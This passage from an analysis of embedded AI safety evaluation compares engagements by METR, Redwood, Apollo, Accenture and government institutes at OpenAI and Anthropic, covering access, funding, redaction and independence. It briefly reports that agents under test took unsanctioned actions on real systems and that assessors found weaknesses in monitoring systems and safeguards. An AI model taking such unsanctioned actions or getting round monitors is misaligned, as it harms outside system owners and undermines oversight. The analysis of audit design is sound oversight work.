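The British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse over a longer period, and the two met weekly. OpenAI gave it versions of models without some of their protections, and monitoring models that let it follow a model's intermediate reasoning. The work led to more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing its policy enforcement, engineering and model training.

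These results are encouraging for standing offices, but most of the 2025 account comes from OpenAI, which could choose the examples. It had little reason to publicise a weakness it couldn't fix or a test the institute ran badly.

### The engagements compared

METR doesn't accept payment for risk assessments, so "METR unpaid" in the table means that its donors bore the cost of its staff.

| Engagement | People and time | Access | Payment | Publication | Main result |
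|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | 1 person, 3 weeks | Part of the agent monitoring and security systems | METR unpaid | METR published an account | Several new weaknesses |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | 3 people, 6 days on site | No queries to the model, no direct access to infrastructure data | METR unpaid | Team published its findings | Account of the agents' behaviour, partly from unreliable AI analysis |
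| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | 2 people, 3 weeks | Code, documents, some technical staff | METR unpaid | Broad summary; redactions undisclosed | Several new weaknesses; repairs not verified |
| METR on Anthropic's research speed, 2026 | About 11 weeks of data | Internal data, private risk report, interviews | METR unpaid | Conclusions published; most key evidence redacted | Progress about twice as fast as a year earlier |
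| METR's team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | 6 people, continuing | Close to that of internal risk assessors | METR unpaid | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Under way |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | 6 people, 4 months | Selected models, training data, approved staff | Unclear | Two reports; limits on what employees say | Under way |
| US and UK institutes on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Joint team, before release | The model | Public funds | Institutes published results | Some dangerous skills measured; safeguards beaten |
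| US CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Expert team, before and after release | Early access to the product | Public funds | OpenAI published a summary | Two flaws, since fixed |
| UK institute on OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | Weekly meetings | Unprotected models, internal policies | Public funds | OpenAI published a summary | More than a dozen reports of weaknesses |

Assessors found weaknesses in nearly every engagement that went deep enough for them to look for any. This suggests that the developers' own checks had left a lot undone, though it doesn't show how serious the weaknesses were or how many more remain. The results also don't show which of the two designs works better, because the private teams looked mainly at what happens inside the companies, while the public institutes looked mainly at products.

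METR did all the private work in the table except Apollo's, sometimes together with Redwood. Brundage and colleagues wanted private auditors partly because several organisations would catch each other's errors, but so far METR, a single non-profit, has done most of the auditing at both companies. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

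### When the test itself goes wrong

Testing AI models can itself cause harm. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a standing public office, and by Irregular, a private contractor appointed to test models' hacking skills, have both led to unsanctioned actions on real systems, so such accidents can happen under either arrangement.

Formal responsibility differs, however. The institute's managers answer to a minister, who answers to Parliament. A contractor answers mainly to its client, which may prefer to settle the matter quietly. The owner of the affected system has no part in either relationship. If the tester built a faulty test environment and the developer supplied a model without its usual limits, each can blame the other. A contract for dangerous tests should therefore state who watches the model, who can stop the test, and who must notify and compensate anyone it harms. A public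 office needs the same rules in writing, since its staff could otherwise blame the developer too.

After the summer's incidents, METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. Because METR was reviewing its own work, an outside check would be more convincing, as it would be for a developer that reviewed itself.

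Attackers can also target auditors. METR disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at its expense, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes that nobody accessed sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses. A small non-profit that holds some of a developer's secrets may be easier to attack than the developer itself. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the developer's own devices, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. A public office might have stronger defences, but a break-in could do much more damage if the office kept every developer's secrets in one place.

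### Who pays the evaluators

METR says that it has never taken money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from their employees or at their direction. It also says that a small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the EU's AI Office. It does accept free tokens, units of model use that it would otherwise have to buy. METR's *Featured Research* page lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided tokens and access.

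Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. For example, METR lists grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. This is a much weaker influence than a fee from Anthropic would be, and a donor who cares about AI safety may want METR to be strict. But refusing a developer's money doesn't remove every connection to people who would profit from the developer's success.

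Access probably matters more to METR than any fee, because it needs developers' permission to study their frontier models. The fear of losing access could tempt an unpaid auditor to keep quiet, much as the fear of losing fees tempts a paid one. There is some evidence that METR has resisted this pressure. In May it said publicly that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave it the most extensive access of any outside evaluator. Still, this is one company's reaction to one critical review, and a finding that threatened a release would be a stronger test.

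Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is more conventional. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). At an average of $200 million a year, Anthropic's half alone would buy as many as 200 deeper audits annually at the price Brundage and colleagues give, so the money must be for building a much larger business than the present work requires.

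Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, but says the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool. The deal isn't exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

Accenture would pass one common test of independence. Its yearly revenue is around $70 billion, so even if it received the whole $200 million, Anthropic would supply about 0.3% of its income, far below the 10% or 15% limits used in other professions. But the fee isn't Accenture's only interest in Anthropic. In December 2025 the two formed a joint business group to sell Claude to large companies, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use it, as Anthropic (2025) announced. A report that damaged Claude's reputation could cost Accenture far more than the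 evaluation contract is worth. The same problem arises when an accounting firm audits a platform under the Digital Services Act and also audits the parent company's accounts.

### The evaluators' own conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, sets out five conditions for credible embedded evaluation. It was published on 18 September, the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership. Evaluators should be independent of the company, and each company should have several with different expertise. They should be able to publish their methods and findings, be protected against retaliation, and have the same access as the company's most privileged employees who do similar work. Some signatories work for organisations that do such evaluations, including METR, SecureBio and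 Transluce, so they would gain from some of the conditions, though all signed in a personal capacity.

The first condition excludes evaluators with "other significant commercial business" with the developer. Accenture fails it on any ordinary reading. Its partnership with Anthropic is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own requirements, which include financial and operational independence from the company, according to Clubic. METR meets the condition as long as its free tokens don't depend on what it finds.

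Both companies have begun to meet the second condition by engaging several organisations. Under that condition, evaluators should also be allowed to explain how their conclusions differ from each other's and from the company's. METR did this in November, when it disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold and reported disagreement within its own team.

The Forum would allow redactions before publication only through a time-limited process, to protect such things as security, privacy and intellectual property. The terms of METR's present team at Anthropic are fairly close to this, because the company has defined the categories for redaction in advance and METR can object in public. Anthropic's right in the November assessment was much broader, because it could remove any information that wasn't public. Apollo's terms at OpenAI forbid redactions made only to hide bad news, but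 the rule on employees' statements has no equivalent in the Forum's conditions. The Forum also wants evaluators to have prompt, unfiltered contact with the company's board, and they could then tell the board about a finding that management wants to remove.

An evaluator's protection against retaliation depends partly on who pays for its work. METR could lose its access to Anthropic and still pay its staff. Faculty's evaluators can't be as sure of their pay while Anthropic funds their work, even if losing that income would barely affect Accenture as a whole.

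OpenAI's terms are furthest from the condition on access. According to Mother Jones, Transluce accepted an agreement under which it can see only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. This makes it difficult to have the candid, private conversations with individual staff members that the Forum wants for evaluators. Transluce accepted these terms two months after its head, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter. It may reasonably have decided that some access was better than none. But if evaluators who agree on minimum conditions still accept less from a developer, the conditions will need support from somebody who can refuse on the evaluators' behalf, such as a regulator.

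Charnock and colleagues agree with much of the Forum's list and add that assessment should be continuous. They argue that models and internal systems change too quickly for occasional visits, and that assessors who stay can test whether fixes work. Where that isn't yet possible, they would accept periodic reviews that last as long as the questions require, with extra reviews after serious incidents. They want the developer to publish its response to each recommendation and, if it refuses to share information, to tell the evaluators why. They also want the most serious unresolved problems to go to the developer's board and eventually to the government.

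Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long compared with the six days in the summer, but would cover only about one major release at the rate Gomez and colleagues give. If nobody renews the agreement, OpenAI will release its next model just after the people who understand the last one have left. METR's arrangement at Anthropic avoids this problem as long as both sides want it to continue.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous presence has drawbacks. Assessors on site will come across secrets unrelated to their task, and working with them will take the developer's staff away from other work. The proposed remedies include standard contracts, a permanent contact person at the company, and a waiting period before an assessor can join a competitor. The waiting period would also protect assessors' independence if it covered jobs at the company they assess. Otherwise, an assessor who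 spends two years inside Anthropic or OpenAI on non-profit or government pay may start to treat the assessment as a chance to get a job there.
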